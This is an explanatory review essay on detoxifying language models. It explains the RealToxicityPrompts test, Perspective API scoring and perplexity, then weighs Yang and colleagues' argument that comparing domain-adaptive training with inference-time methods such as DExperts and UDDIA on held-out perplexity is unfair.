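# Can domain-adaptive fine-tuning and inference-time detoxification be fairly compared on perplexity?

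## Toxic text, perplexity and how detoxified models are scored

Detoxification means changing a language model so it writes fewer insults, threats, slurs and other abusive passages. One family of methods, domain-adaptive training, trains the pretrained model (the base model) further on selected text, usually text with little toxicity. The other, inference-time methods, leaves the base model's weights unchanged and alters how the model picks words as it writes. Both are also used for debiasing, which means reducing stereotypes about social groups.

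Researchers who compare domain-adaptive fine-tuning with inference-time detoxification usually report the toxicity of the generated text and its perplexity, a measure of language quality. In *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022) objected that a direct comparison on perplexity "might be unfair" because domain-adaptive training uses extra data and requires extra training. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what perplexity measures, which depends on how a language model produces text.

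### How a language model picks the next word

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model behind much of the early research on detoxification, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 of them. The neural network first computes a score for each token, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results:

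p(token i) = exp(logit i) / sum of exp(logit j) over all tokens j

Softmax makes every probability positive, and the probabilities add up to 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After the words "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

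Because the probabilities must add up to 1, a change to one logit changes the probability of every token. Lowering the logit of "all" by 2 reduces its probability from 0.44 to about 0.10 and raises the probabilities of the other three words, with "the" reaching about 0.53. Several inference-time methods lower the logits of words likely to lead to toxic text.

To generate text, the software draws a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats. Choosing the tokens is called decoding. Jurafsky and Martin explain that plain random draws work badly because, although each odd token is improbable, there are so many that the software draws them often enough to produce strange sentences. Nucleus sampling, a common remedy, limits the draw to the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total, often 0.9. In the example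 above, "all", "the" and "your" together reach 0.92, so "that" is excluded.

A model learns these probabilities from an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next, whether or not the text is worth imitating. Jurafsky and Martin note that a model trained on many sentences like "The professor said that he" may come to associate professors only with male pronouns. Models learn abusive language in the same way.

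Estimates of how much toxic text a corpus contains depend on the corpus and on how toxicity is measured. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, ran an automatic classifier over GPT-2's training text, about 8 million documents that OpenAI had collected from links posted on Reddit. They estimated that 4.3% of the documents were toxic, compared with 2.1% in OpenWebText, an open replica of the same corpus. At least 40,000 of GPT-2's training documents had also been linked on r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit had quarantined, and another 4,000 on r/WhiteRights, which it had banned. Newer corpora look similar. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, put the toxic share at 2.1% to 4.1% across Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, three large collections of web pages, though their definition also covers health disinformation and the promotion of self-harm.

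Toxic text matters even when it makes up only a few percent of the training data, and using a larger model does not fix this. In *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022) compared five models trained on the same corpus, ranging from 126 million to 530 billion parameters. All five were about equally toxic, so they concluded that the toxicity comes from the training data, not model size.

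### The RealToxicityPrompts test

The usual test of a model's toxicity is RealToxicityPrompts, published by Gehman and colleagues. They scored sentences from OpenWebText for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, divided the scale into four equal bands and took 25,000 sentences from each. They then split each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens long on average, as a prompt for the model under test to continue.

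With this sampling, half of the original sentences score above 0.5, compared with a few percent in a random sample of web documents. But only about 22,000 of the 100,000 prompts are toxic, because the offensive part of a sentence is usually in only one half. Researchers therefore report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. The results for non-toxic prompts show whether a model produces toxic text even when the prompt contains none.

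For each prompt the model generates 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and a classifier scores each of them. Two summary figures follow:

- Expected maximum toxicity: take the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, then average these maxima over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability: the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability both depend only on each prompt's most toxic continuation. Expected maximum toxicity measures how toxic that continuation is on average, and toxicity probability measures how often it counts as toxic. A prompt with one toxic continuation out of 25 therefore counts as much towards toxicity probability as a prompt with 25 toxic ones.

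Gehman and colleagues ran the test on five set-ups: GPT-1 (trained on books), the smallest GPT-2, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and CTRL with two settings. CTRL accepts a code for the kind of text wanted, which they set once to web text and once to Wikipedia.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
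|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL (web text) | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL (Wikipedia) | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

GPT-2's toxicity probability of 0.48 means that 48% of non-toxic prompts produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, not that 48% of continuations were toxic. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, generated one continuation per prompt with the same small GPT-2 and found that about 4.2% of the continuations of non-toxic prompts scored above 0.5. The two results are compatible. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same 4.2% risk, 25 attempts would produce at least one toxic continuation for about 66% of prompts. The measured 48% is lower, which suggests that the risk is concentrated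 in certain prompts. This arithmetic is rough because the two studies scored their text about six years apart, but Gehman and colleagues found direct evidence of this concentration. In their study, 1,225 prompts drew at least one continuation with a score of 0.9 from each of the five set-ups. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. Others were innocuous but ended in an opening quotation mark or in a phrase such as "full of".

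The test is still in use. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) applies a subset of 1,200 toxic prompts to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) tested seven newer models on prompts from a later benchmark. They found that base models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B still continue toxic prompts with toxic text, though the versions trained to follow instructions did so less often. Zhang and colleagues define "toxicity probability" differently, so their percentages are not comparable with those in the table.

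### Perspective API, the classifier behind the scores

The toxicity scores in nearly all of this work come from Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. It gives a short piece of text a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. The version Gehman and colleagues used was a neural network trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service.

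Researchers disagree about what the toxicity score means. Gehman and colleagues read it as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw calibrates the model. Hartmann and colleagues reply that the scores cannot be read this way, because Jigsaw normalises them against a data set in which half the comments are toxic. If they are right, a score of 0.5 means an even chance of toxicity only in a collection where half the texts are toxic, and a much smaller chance in ordinary text. The 0.5 cut-off is then a convention. Researchers can still use it to rank two methods on the same prompts, provided the classifier errs in the same way on the output of both.

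That proviso matters. RealToxicityPrompts reports a check in which three of its authors judged 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 continuations. Their judgments correlated with the classifier's scores at 0.83 on the web documents but only 0.65 on the machine-written text, which is the kind the test depends on. Wang and colleagues also collected human ratings, but they reported a strong correlation. Perspective API tends to overrate the toxicity of text in African-American English and of harmless sentences that mention an identity, such as "I am a gay man", and it tends to miss hateful text that contains no offensive words.

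Researchers also use Perspective API to choose the clean text for domain-adaptive training, so they select the training data and score the trained model with the same classifier. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular because a model that has learned the classifier's errors will score well on a test that contains the same errors. Jigsaw has also retrained the service over the years, and scores from different years do not match exactly. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until 31 December 2026 and will have no direct replacement.

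### Perplexity and the need for a second measure

A model can easily get a low toxicity score while being useless, for example by continuing every prompt with a row of commas or a random string of harmless words. Wang and colleagues therefore required a detoxification method to preserve the model's quality as well as reduce toxicity. They measured quality by accuracy on nine language tasks and by perplexity, which takes less compute and is far more common in this literature.

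Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × sum of log p(token i, given the tokens before it) )

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The negative natural logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079. Their average is 1.386, and e to the power of 1.386 is 4, which is the perplexity. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is also 4. A perplexity of 4 means that the model predicted the text about as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step. Lower is better, and the minimum is 1, which a model would reach if it gave every token in the text a probability of 1.

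Because perplexity averages log probabilities, a single very improbable token can dominate the result. If the third token in the example had a probability of 0.000125 instead of 0.125, the perplexity would be 40, even with the other two predictions unchanged. Detoxification methods make some tokens much less probable, so this sensitivity directly affects their scores.

Toxicity and perplexity can move independently. In the five models that Wang and colleagues compared, perplexity on text set aside from the training corpus fell from 17.76 for the smallest model to 6.27 for the largest, while toxicity probability over the whole set of prompts stayed between 57% and 59%.

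Perplexity figures from different papers are hard to compare, even when the model is the same. Perplexity depends on how the model divides text into tokens, so Jurafsky and Martin advise using it only to compare models that share a tokenizer. It also depends on how much preceding text the model has for each prediction. In Hugging Face's software documentation, *Perplexity of fixed-length models* shows this for GPT-2 Large on WikiText-2, a benchmark made from Wikipedia articles. The perplexity is 19.44 when the text is cut into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, and 16.44 when the blocks overlap by half, which gives most tokens more preceding text. Yang and colleagues used windows of only 200 tokens and reported 22.79 for the same model and benchmark. The highest and lowest of these figures differ by about six points, and some of the differences that papers report between detoxification methods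 are smaller than that.

The formula also doesn't specify which text to score. Some researchers compute perplexity on human-written text, others on text the detoxified model generates, and both call the result perplexity.

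## How the two families of methods change a model's predictions

Perplexity depends on the probability that the model gives to each token in the scored text. Domain-adaptive training changes those probabilities before generation, whereas inference-time methods adjust them during generation or discard some of the generated text.

The effect on a single token can be measured by the change in its loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the token's probability used in the perplexity formula. Loss is measured in nats.

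### Training on selected text: DAPT and SGEAT

Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) is a general technique for adjusting a model to a new kind of text. Gehman and colleagues used it to detoxify GPT-2. They scored the documents in OpenWebText with Perspective API, kept the least toxic 2% (about 150,000 documents) and trained the model further on them.

Like the original training, domain-adaptive fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss on each token that actually comes next. The model predicts each token from the true preceding tokens, not its own guesses, a procedure known as teacher forcing.

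DAPT makes toxic words less likely indirectly. The selected documents seldom contain insults, so training raises the probability of other words where an insult could have appeared. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, the insults become less likely. The model uses the same weights in every context, so this change carries over to prompts unlike anything in the training documents. The model also picks up whatever else the selected documents have in common, such as their topics and style.

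Papers use the name DAPT for somewhat different recipes. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, kept 10,000 documents that scored below 25% on each of six attributes, including threats and profanity, and trained on them for three epochs. Gehman and colleagues also tried a variant called attribute conditioning, in which they put a "toxic" or "non-toxic" marker before each training document and later put the non-toxic marker before each prompt.

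Wang and colleagues replaced the web documents with text from the model itself. Their method, SGEAT (Self-Generation Enabled domain-Adaptive Training), has four steps:

1. Choose prompts, or use none.
2. Let the base model generate 100,000 documents of up to 1,000 tokens each.
3. Score the documents with Perspective API and keep the less toxic half.
4. Train the base model further on that half, with the same loss as in DAPT.

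SGEAT has three variants, which differ only in the first step. The standard variant uses no prompts. The heuristic variant uses handwritten prompts inspired by Perspective API's definition of toxicity. For the augmented variant, Wang and colleagues took the least toxic documents the model had generated without a prompt, cut each in half and used the first halves as prompts for more text.

Training a model on a huge, unfiltered sample of its own text, generated by plain random draws, would hardly change its predictions, because the sample would already match them. SGEAT's sample differs from the model's predictions because the filter removes the more toxic half and nucleus sampling, with a cut-off of 0.9, leaves out improbable tokens. Training on this text should therefore make toxic passages less probable, but it should also lower the probability of rare tokens in general, including harmless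 ones.

Wang and colleagues give another reason for using self-generated text. During ordinary training, a model predicts each token from human-written text, but during generation it predicts from its own output. Training on generated text reduces this mismatch, which is called exposure bias.

Domain-adaptive training does not have to change every weight. Wang and colleagues also tested adapters, small extra layers inserted into each layer of the network. They trained only the adapters, not the original weights. This still counts as domain-adaptive training here, because it happens before the model is used and the finished model generates text in the ordinary way.

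### Banning words and discarding continuations

Word banning is the simplest inference-time method. Gehman and colleagues gave zero probability to every word on a public list of profanity, slurs and swearwords. In practice, the software does this by setting the logits of banned tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. The softmax then distributes the lost probability among the remaining tokens in proportion to their original probabilities. If the banned tokens had a total probability of 0.2, every other probability is divided by 0.8.

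A listed word or phrase may consist of several tokens, so Schick and colleagues blocked only the token that would complete it. Their list of 403 entries included the phrase "tied up", which is harmless in most contexts. A list also misses toxic sentences made of ordinary words, such as Wang and colleagues' example "poor people don't deserve to live in nice houses".

Gehman and colleagues also tested a softer version, vocabulary shifting. From labelled text they learned how strongly each token is associated with toxic and with non-toxic writing. They added a multiple of that association to the token's logit, which raises the probability of non-toxic tokens. No probability reaches zero, but a token receives the same adjustment whatever comes before it.

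Rejection sampling selects among whole continuations and leaves the model's individual predictions unchanged. In Wang and colleagues' version, the base model generates a continuation and Perspective API scores it. If the score classifies the continuation as toxic, the model generates another, up to four in total. If all four are toxic, the method returns the one with the lowest score.

The effect of rejection sampling depends on the prompt. If half of the base model's continuations are toxic, all four attempts fail with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If 90% are toxic, all four fail about 66% of the time. Rejection sampling doesn't change the relative probabilities of the non-toxic continuations. In the first case, each becomes 1.875 times as probable as before. A token becomes rarer only to the extent that the continuations containing it tend to score as toxic.

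### Reweighting tokens with other language models: DExperts and GeDi

A method can take context into account by asking another language model which words toxic text would use at this point. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, use two additional models. They trained one, the expert, on non-toxic online comments and the other, the anti-expert, on toxic ones. At every step all three models receive the same text so far, and each produces a logit for every token. DExperts combines them as follows:

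new probabilities = softmax( base logits + α × (expert logits − anti-expert logits) )

The number α sets the strength of the intervention. At 0 the base model's predictions are unchanged. Liu and colleagues mostly used 2. Because softmax is based on exponentials, adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, and the formula can also be written this way:

new probability ∝ base probability × (expert probability / anti-expert probability)^α

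The sign ∝ means "proportional to". After the multiplication, the software divides each result by the sum of all the results so that they add up to 1. The table below applies the formula to a made-up vocabulary of three tokens, with α = 2.

| Token | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | (Expert / anti-expert)² | Base × ratio² | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.56 |
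| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.400 | 0.37 |

The anti-expert assigns B twice the probability that the expert does, so B loses most of its probability. C gains because the expert assigns it a higher probability than the anti-expert does. The expert and anti-expert assign A the same probability, but A still falls from 0.60 to 0.56 because the products add up to 1.075 and the software divides each of them by that sum.

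Now suppose the three models are predicting an existing text in which B is the next token. Its loss rises from 1.20 to 2.66 nats. In a ten-token text where the other nine losses stayed the same, this change would raise the perplexity by about 16%. If C were the next token instead, its loss would fall from 2.30 to 0.99 nats. DExperts can therefore raise or lower perplexity on an existing text, depending on how often the text contains tokens that the anti-expert favours.

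Those tokens need not be offensive themselves. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", after which the toxic model assigns a higher probability to "her" than to "his". DExperts would lower the probability of "her" here, although a news report might well continue with that word.

When DExperts generates text, it first cuts the vocabulary down to the tokens that nucleus sampling would keep for the base model, then brings in the other two models. With a cut-off of 0.9, A and B in the example together reach the limit, so C drops out. The final probabilities are then 0.89 for A and 0.11 for B. The truncation stops the expert from promoting a token that the base model considers very unlikely, but it also gives every excluded token zero probability.

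Liu and colleagues also tested a version in which the base model takes the expert's place. In the example, this changes the probabilities to about 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. C now falls instead of rising, because the base model gives it less probability than the anti-expert does. A gains because the formula multiplies the base model's logits by 1 + α, which widens the existing gaps between them.

Domain-adaptive training can also produce the expert. For DExperts, Wang and colleagues used their DAPT model as the expert and trained an anti-expert on toxic web documents.

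*Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding* (Niu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses only a toxic model alongside the base model, and subtracts probabilities instead of logits. A token's new probability is its base probability plus α times the difference between the base and toxic probabilities, with negative results set to zero. In the example, with α = 2, C would get 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the method would exclude it.

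GeDi, published a year before DExperts, uses a single additional model that can make two kinds of prediction. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, trained a medium-sized GPT-2 on labelled text with a code for the class in front. Given the non-toxic code, the model predicts how non-toxic text would continue; given the toxic code, it predicts how toxic text would continue. GeDi runs it both ways at each step and applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for working backwards from evidence to its likely source. If both classes are equally common:

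P(non-toxic | text) = P(text | non-toxic) / ( P(text | non-toxic) + P(text | toxic) )

Here "text" means everything generated so far plus one candidate token. The two runs give this figure for every candidate at once, whereas an ordinary classifier would have to process each candidate separately. Krause and colleagues also adjust the formula for text length so that the result does not become extreme as the text grows.

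GeDi then multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate by P(non-toxic | text) raised to a power ω greater than 1, and rescales the results. We can reuse the table's numbers, treating the expert column as the prediction for non-toxic text and the anti-expert column as the prediction for toxic text. If the token being predicted is the first one, B has a 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3 chance of belonging to non-toxic text. With ω = 2, B's probability falls from 0.30 to about 0.15.

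In a second step, GeDi sets the probability of some tokens to zero. It ranks the tokens by their chance of belonging to non-toxic text and keeps the top ones until they hold a set share of the reweighted probability. It also keeps any other token whose chance is above a fixed threshold, and removes the rest.

Both methods compare two predictions because a model trained on comments or reviews favours their vocabulary. In Krause and colleagues' example, a model trained on film reviews makes "cinematic" probable under the code for either class. The comparison cancels that preference and leaves mainly the difference between the classes. Liu and colleagues likewise trained their expert on comments from the same source as the toxic comments.

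### Self-debiasing: prompting the base model for toxic text

Schick and colleagues obtain the second prediction from the base model itself. At each step their method, self-debiasing, runs the model twice, once on the ordinary text and once on the same text with an introduction such as "The following text contains a threat:". Words that become more probable after the introduction are presumably the ones to avoid. For each word w the method computes a difference:

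Δ(w) = ordinary probability − probability after the introduction

If Δ is zero or positive, the method leaves the word's ordinary probability unchanged. If Δ is negative, it multiplies that probability by e^(λΔ), where the constant λ sets the strength. It then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. For example, if a word has a probability of 0.3 ordinarily and 0.4 after the introduction, Δ is −0.1. With λ at 10, the factor is e^(−1), or about 0.37. With λ at 50, it is about 0.007.

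Schick and colleagues considered a harsher rule that gives every word with a negative Δ a probability of zero. They rejected it because a text's perplexity becomes infinite if even one word that appears in it has a probability of zero. The softer rule had the same problem at first, because some factors were so small that the computer rounded the resulting probabilities to zero, so they never let the factor fall below 0.01. In the example with λ at 50, the method would use 0.01 instead of 0.007.

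Self-debiasing depends on the difference between two probabilities, whereas DExperts depends on their ratio, so their effects on rare words differ widely. For example, if a slur's ordinary probability is 0.0001 and rises to 0.001 when the model is prompted for toxic text, the difference is only −0.0009, and self-debiasing lowers the slur's weight by about 9% even with λ at 100. If an expert gave the slur a probability of 0.0001 and an anti-expert gave it 0.001, DExperts with α at 2 would divide its weight by 100. Self-debiasing therefore acts mainly on words that are fairly probable after the toxic prompt.

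Schick and colleagues decided against the simpler approach of asking for text that does *not* contain a threat, partly because language models of the time handled negation badly. Asking for the unwanted text also lets them handle several attributes at once. They run the model with one introduction for each attribute and use the most negative difference for each word.

In *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2023) apply a similar contrast inside the network. They run the model once with a toxic introduction and once with a polite one, measure how its attention layers' outputs differ, and then subtract that difference while the model processes the original prompt.

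### Changing the network's internal state: PPLM and UDDIA

PPLM, the Plug and Play Language Model, also intervenes inside the network, but it relies on a classifier. While a transformer such as GPT-2 generates text, it stores two sets of numbers for each earlier token in each layer, called keys and values. All the influence of the earlier text on the next prediction passes through these stored numbers. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, therefore change the keys and values and leave the weights alone. For each new token, PPLM goes through these steps:

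1. The model processes the text so far, and a small classifier estimates from its internal state how likely the text is to be toxic.
2. The software computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the stored keys and values to make the text less toxic according to the classifier.
3. It moves the keys and values a small distance in that direction. It usually repeats the estimate and the move 3 to 10 times.
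4. The model predicts the next token from the altered keys and values, and the software draws a token from the new probabilities.

Dathathri and colleagues warn that these changes, if unchecked, quickly lead to unrealistic text that merely fools the classifier. PPLM has two safeguards. While computing the gradient it adds a penalty for moving away from the base model's prediction, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Afterwards it blends the new and old probabilities:

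final probability ∝ (new probability)^γ × (old probability)^(1−γ)

Dathathri and colleagues found that values of γ between 0.8 and 0.95 work well, which leaves most of the weight on the new prediction. With γ at 0.9, if PPLM has lowered a token's probability from 0.30 to 0.03, mixing in the original prediction raises it only to about 0.04 before rescaling.

Yang and colleagues raised their objection to the perplexity comparison in the paper that introduced UDDIA, their own inference-time method. UDDIA uses PPLM's toxicity classifier but changes a different part of the network, the bias terms, which are constants that the network adds to its calculations in each layer. These terms make up a small fraction of the weights, and UDDIA changes them only while it generates, so the stored model stays the same.

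At each step, UDDIA computes the gradient of the classifier's toxicity loss, uses it to adjust the bias terms, and predicts the next token with the adjusted terms. It begins by adjusting only the upper half of the layers (18 of 36 in GPT-2 Large). These layers are closest to the output, so computing the gradient only for them takes less computation.

UDDIA also has a mechanism that Yang and colleagues call "redo". When a continuation is complete, UDDIA computes its perplexity. If the perplexity is above a set threshold (30 or 40 in the main experiments), UDDIA generates another continuation with fewer layers adjusted. It repeats this until a continuation falls below the threshold. If none does, it returns the one with the lowest perplexity.

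Redo resembles rejection sampling, except that it rejects text for high perplexity instead of high toxicity. Each new attempt also intervenes less, so the text moves closer to what the base model would have generated. UDDIA therefore selects its output partly by perplexity, and Yang and colleagues then compare it with other methods on the same kind of measure.

### Newer inference-time methods

More recent methods also adjust each prediction but use simpler sources of information about toxicity. In *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, Deng and Raffel (2023) train a small model to score text between 0 and 1, with higher scores for less toxic text. At each step, this model scores the text that would result from each of the most probable next tokens. The method then multiplies each score by a strength setting, β, and adds the result to the token's logit. With β at 10, the probability of a token that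 scores 0.9 increases by a factor of about 148 relative to that of a token that scores 0.4.

Self-disciplined autoregressive sampling (SASA), described by Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, uses the base model's own internal representations instead of a separate scoring model. Labelled examples are used to find a linear boundary between toxic and non-toxic text in those representations. The further a candidate token would place the text on the non-toxic side of the boundary, the more SASA raises that token's logit.

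Self-constrained decoding contrasts predictions from different layers of the same network. *DSCD* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes a next-token prediction from each of several intermediate layers and from the last layer. It combines the intermediate predictions into an estimate of how toxic text would continue, then favours tokens that have a higher probability in the last layer than in this estimate. It excludes any token whose probability in the last layer is too low.

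## The argument that the comparison is unfair

The objection from Yang and colleagues concerns held-out perplexity, which measures how well a modified model predicts existing text outside its training data. They raised the objection in an appendix to their UDDIA paper, after other researchers had begun to judge detoxified models by this measure.

### The turn to held-out perplexity

Liu and colleagues instead judged quality on generated text when they tested DExperts. They had each method continue a set of prompts, then measured output perplexity, which is how improbable the continuations were under a larger model, GPT-2 XL. Yang and colleagues used the same prompts and the same scoring model in their main experiments, and copied the figures for competing methods from Liu and colleagues' results.

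Gehman and colleagues had already measured perplexity in 2020, on a held-out test set from the corpus behind GPT-2. The base model scored 18.04 and DAPT 18.57. Vocabulary shifting, an inference-time method, scored 18.13 at a weak setting and 19.00 at a stronger one, so neither type of method was clearly ahead. Gehman and colleagues reported these figures in an appendix to check that detoxification had not damaged the model, and did not rank the methods by them.

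In February 2022, Wang and colleagues reported held-out perplexity as a main result, with both kinds of method in one table. DExperts nearly doubled the base model's perplexity, while DAPT raised it by about 2%.

The UDDIA paper appeared that October, and Yang and colleagues presented it as a poster at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2023. In the appendix, they say they had not used held-out perplexity before because they regard open-ended writing as a task in its own right, so they had judged the text their method generated. They also answer whether the held-out results mean researchers should give up on inference-time methods. The wording suggests they added the held-out test while revising the paper.

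### The test on WikiText-2

Yang and colleagues followed Wang and colleagues' example but used a different text, the WikiText-2 test set. Wang and colleagues had used held-out text from their models' training corpus, whereas WikiText-2 does not come from GPT-2's training corpus.

The base model, GPT-2 Large, read the text in 200-token windows, each starting 100 tokens after the previous one, so it had 100 to 199 preceding tokens for most predictions. Yang and colleagues chose short windows to match the detoxification test more closely, although the passages in that test are much shorter.

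| Method | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Average loss per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large (base model) | 22.79 | 3.13 |
| Trigger | 26.23 | 3.27 |
| UDDIA | 1,580.20 | 7.37 |
| DExperts | 45,707.24 | 10.73 |

Trigger puts in front of the prompt a fixed string of tokens that a search procedure picks in advance for its effect on what the model writes. Trigger's perplexity is 15% higher than the base model's, UDDIA's is 69 times as high, and DExperts' is about 2,000 times as high. A model that gave each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens the same probability would have a perplexity of about 50,000, and DExperts did hardly better. Yang and colleagues attribute DExperts' high perplexity mainly to the online comments on which Liu and colleagues trained the expert and anti-expert. The averages don't show whether DExperts made most tokens less probable or gave a few of them almost no probability.

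UDDIA's perplexity of 1,580 was measured without the method's redo mechanism. Under teacher forcing, the model only scores existing text, so redo has no generated continuation to reject. Yang and colleagues therefore adjusted the upper half of the layers throughout, which is a harsher intervention than the one in the paper's main results. In a separate experiment on 1,000 prompts, text generated with this setting had a perplexity of 47.08, compared with 22.40 when redo was active.

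The table has no row for DAPT or any other domain-adaptive training, so it doesn't contain the comparison that Yang and colleagues call unfair. The only method in it that they group with DAPT is Trigger, because finding a trigger also takes data and, by their account, several hours of searching. But Trigger leaves the model's weights unchanged, and in the main text they list it among the decoding methods. Their objection therefore applies to Wang and colleagues' table, or to a comparison that readers might make by combining results from the two papers.

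### The premises of the argument

Yang and colleagues write that inference-time methods take their signals only from models or classifiers trained on out-of-domain data, such as online comments. DAPT and Trigger, by contrast, "get access to extra data and bring additional training costs". They conclude that a direct comparison on held-out perplexity might therefore be unfair.

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

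1. Domain-adaptive training gets extra data and inference-time methods do not.
2. The extra data lowers held-out perplexity.
3. Domain-adaptive training also requires further training, which inference-time methods avoid.
4. A comparison is fair only if the methods have equal resources of these kinds.

If all four hold, it is unfair to rank the two families by held-out perplexity.

Yang and colleagues state the premises about extra data and extra training in the passage. A paragraph later, they argue that DAPT predicts held-out text better, and so has lower perplexity, because it trains on OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's original training data. They never state that fairness requires equal resources, but their conclusion that the comparison is unfair depends on that premise.

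If suitable data improves a model's predictions, part of DAPT's good perplexity score is due to the data, and the score overstates the merit of the method. Training compute alone doesn't change a perplexity score, so researchers can answer an objection about compute by reporting it next to the perplexity. The difference in compute would make the ranking itself misleading only if an inference-time method could have scored better with the same compute budget.

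The claim that extra data "lowers" perplexity could mean that DAPT gives lower perplexity than the base model, or only that it gives lower perplexity than the same training on less suitable text would. The argument requires only the second, weaker claim. If a model trained further on web documents predicts Wikipedia better than one trained further on online comments, the choice of data has helped it, even if both predict Wikipedia worse than the base model does.

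The objection is limited to held-out perplexity. In their main results, Yang and colleagues compare UDDIA with DAPT on output perplexity without warning that the comparison may be unfair, although DAPT had the same extra data and training. UDDIA did better, scoring 22.64 or 26.92, depending on its threshold, against 31.21 for DAPT. This is consistent with their objection, because an advantage for DAPT casts no doubt on a result in which UDDIA did better. Still, they questioned fairness only on the measure where inference-time methods did badly.

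### UDDIA's claim to need no training data

Yang and colleagues say in their abstract that UDDIA works "without any training data". In the appendix, they write that the classifiers behind such methods were trained on comments released on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions.

Both statements can be true only on a narrow reading. Yang and colleagues did not train the language model on any new text, and they took UDDIA's toxicity classifier from PPLM. But someone had to collect and label the comments and train that classifier. The abstract's claim suits the debiasing half of UDDIA better, because that half has no trained classifier. It starts from short lists of words such as "she" and "woman", and uses the language model's numerical representations to estimate how strongly each word leans towards one group.

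Taken literally, the premise that only domain-adaptive training gets extra data conflicts with the appendix in which it appears. A more charitable version is that both families use extra data, but DAPT's data is similar to the model's original training text and the classifiers' data is not. Inference-time methods would then be at a disadvantage more because of the kind of data they use than the amount.

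Researchers still present the absence of training as an advantage. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) does so in its title. Its baselines include Reward-Augmented Decoding and SASA, two inference-time methods that do learn from labelled text.

### Comparing systems and comparing ideas

One reply to the objection is that people who use a model care about what the finished model does, including how well it predicts ordinary text, regardless of how much data its developers had. Wang and colleagues judge DExperts this way, pointing out that it left their model of 1.3 billion parameters with worse perplexity and lower accuracy on language tasks than an untreated model of 126 million. Gehman and colleagues likewise measured perplexity with each method switched on, as it would be in use.

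On this view, DAPT's use of OpenWebText also doesn't matter, because the corpus is publicly available. A developer who wants a less toxic model can use the corpus too, and has no reason to ignore a better model because a rival method didn't use that data.

A developer's access to a model can still determine which methods are possible. When Liu and colleagues applied DExperts to a version of GPT-3, they could see only the 100 most probable tokens at each step through OpenAI's service. That was enough for DExperts to reduce the toxicity probability from 51.5% to 11.1%. DAPT would have required access to train the model's weights, so a developer in this position could not use it, however low its perplexity.

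The objection and the reply concern different questions. A developer choosing which system to deploy can compare the finished systems as they are, including what they cost to run, without equalising the resources that went into them.

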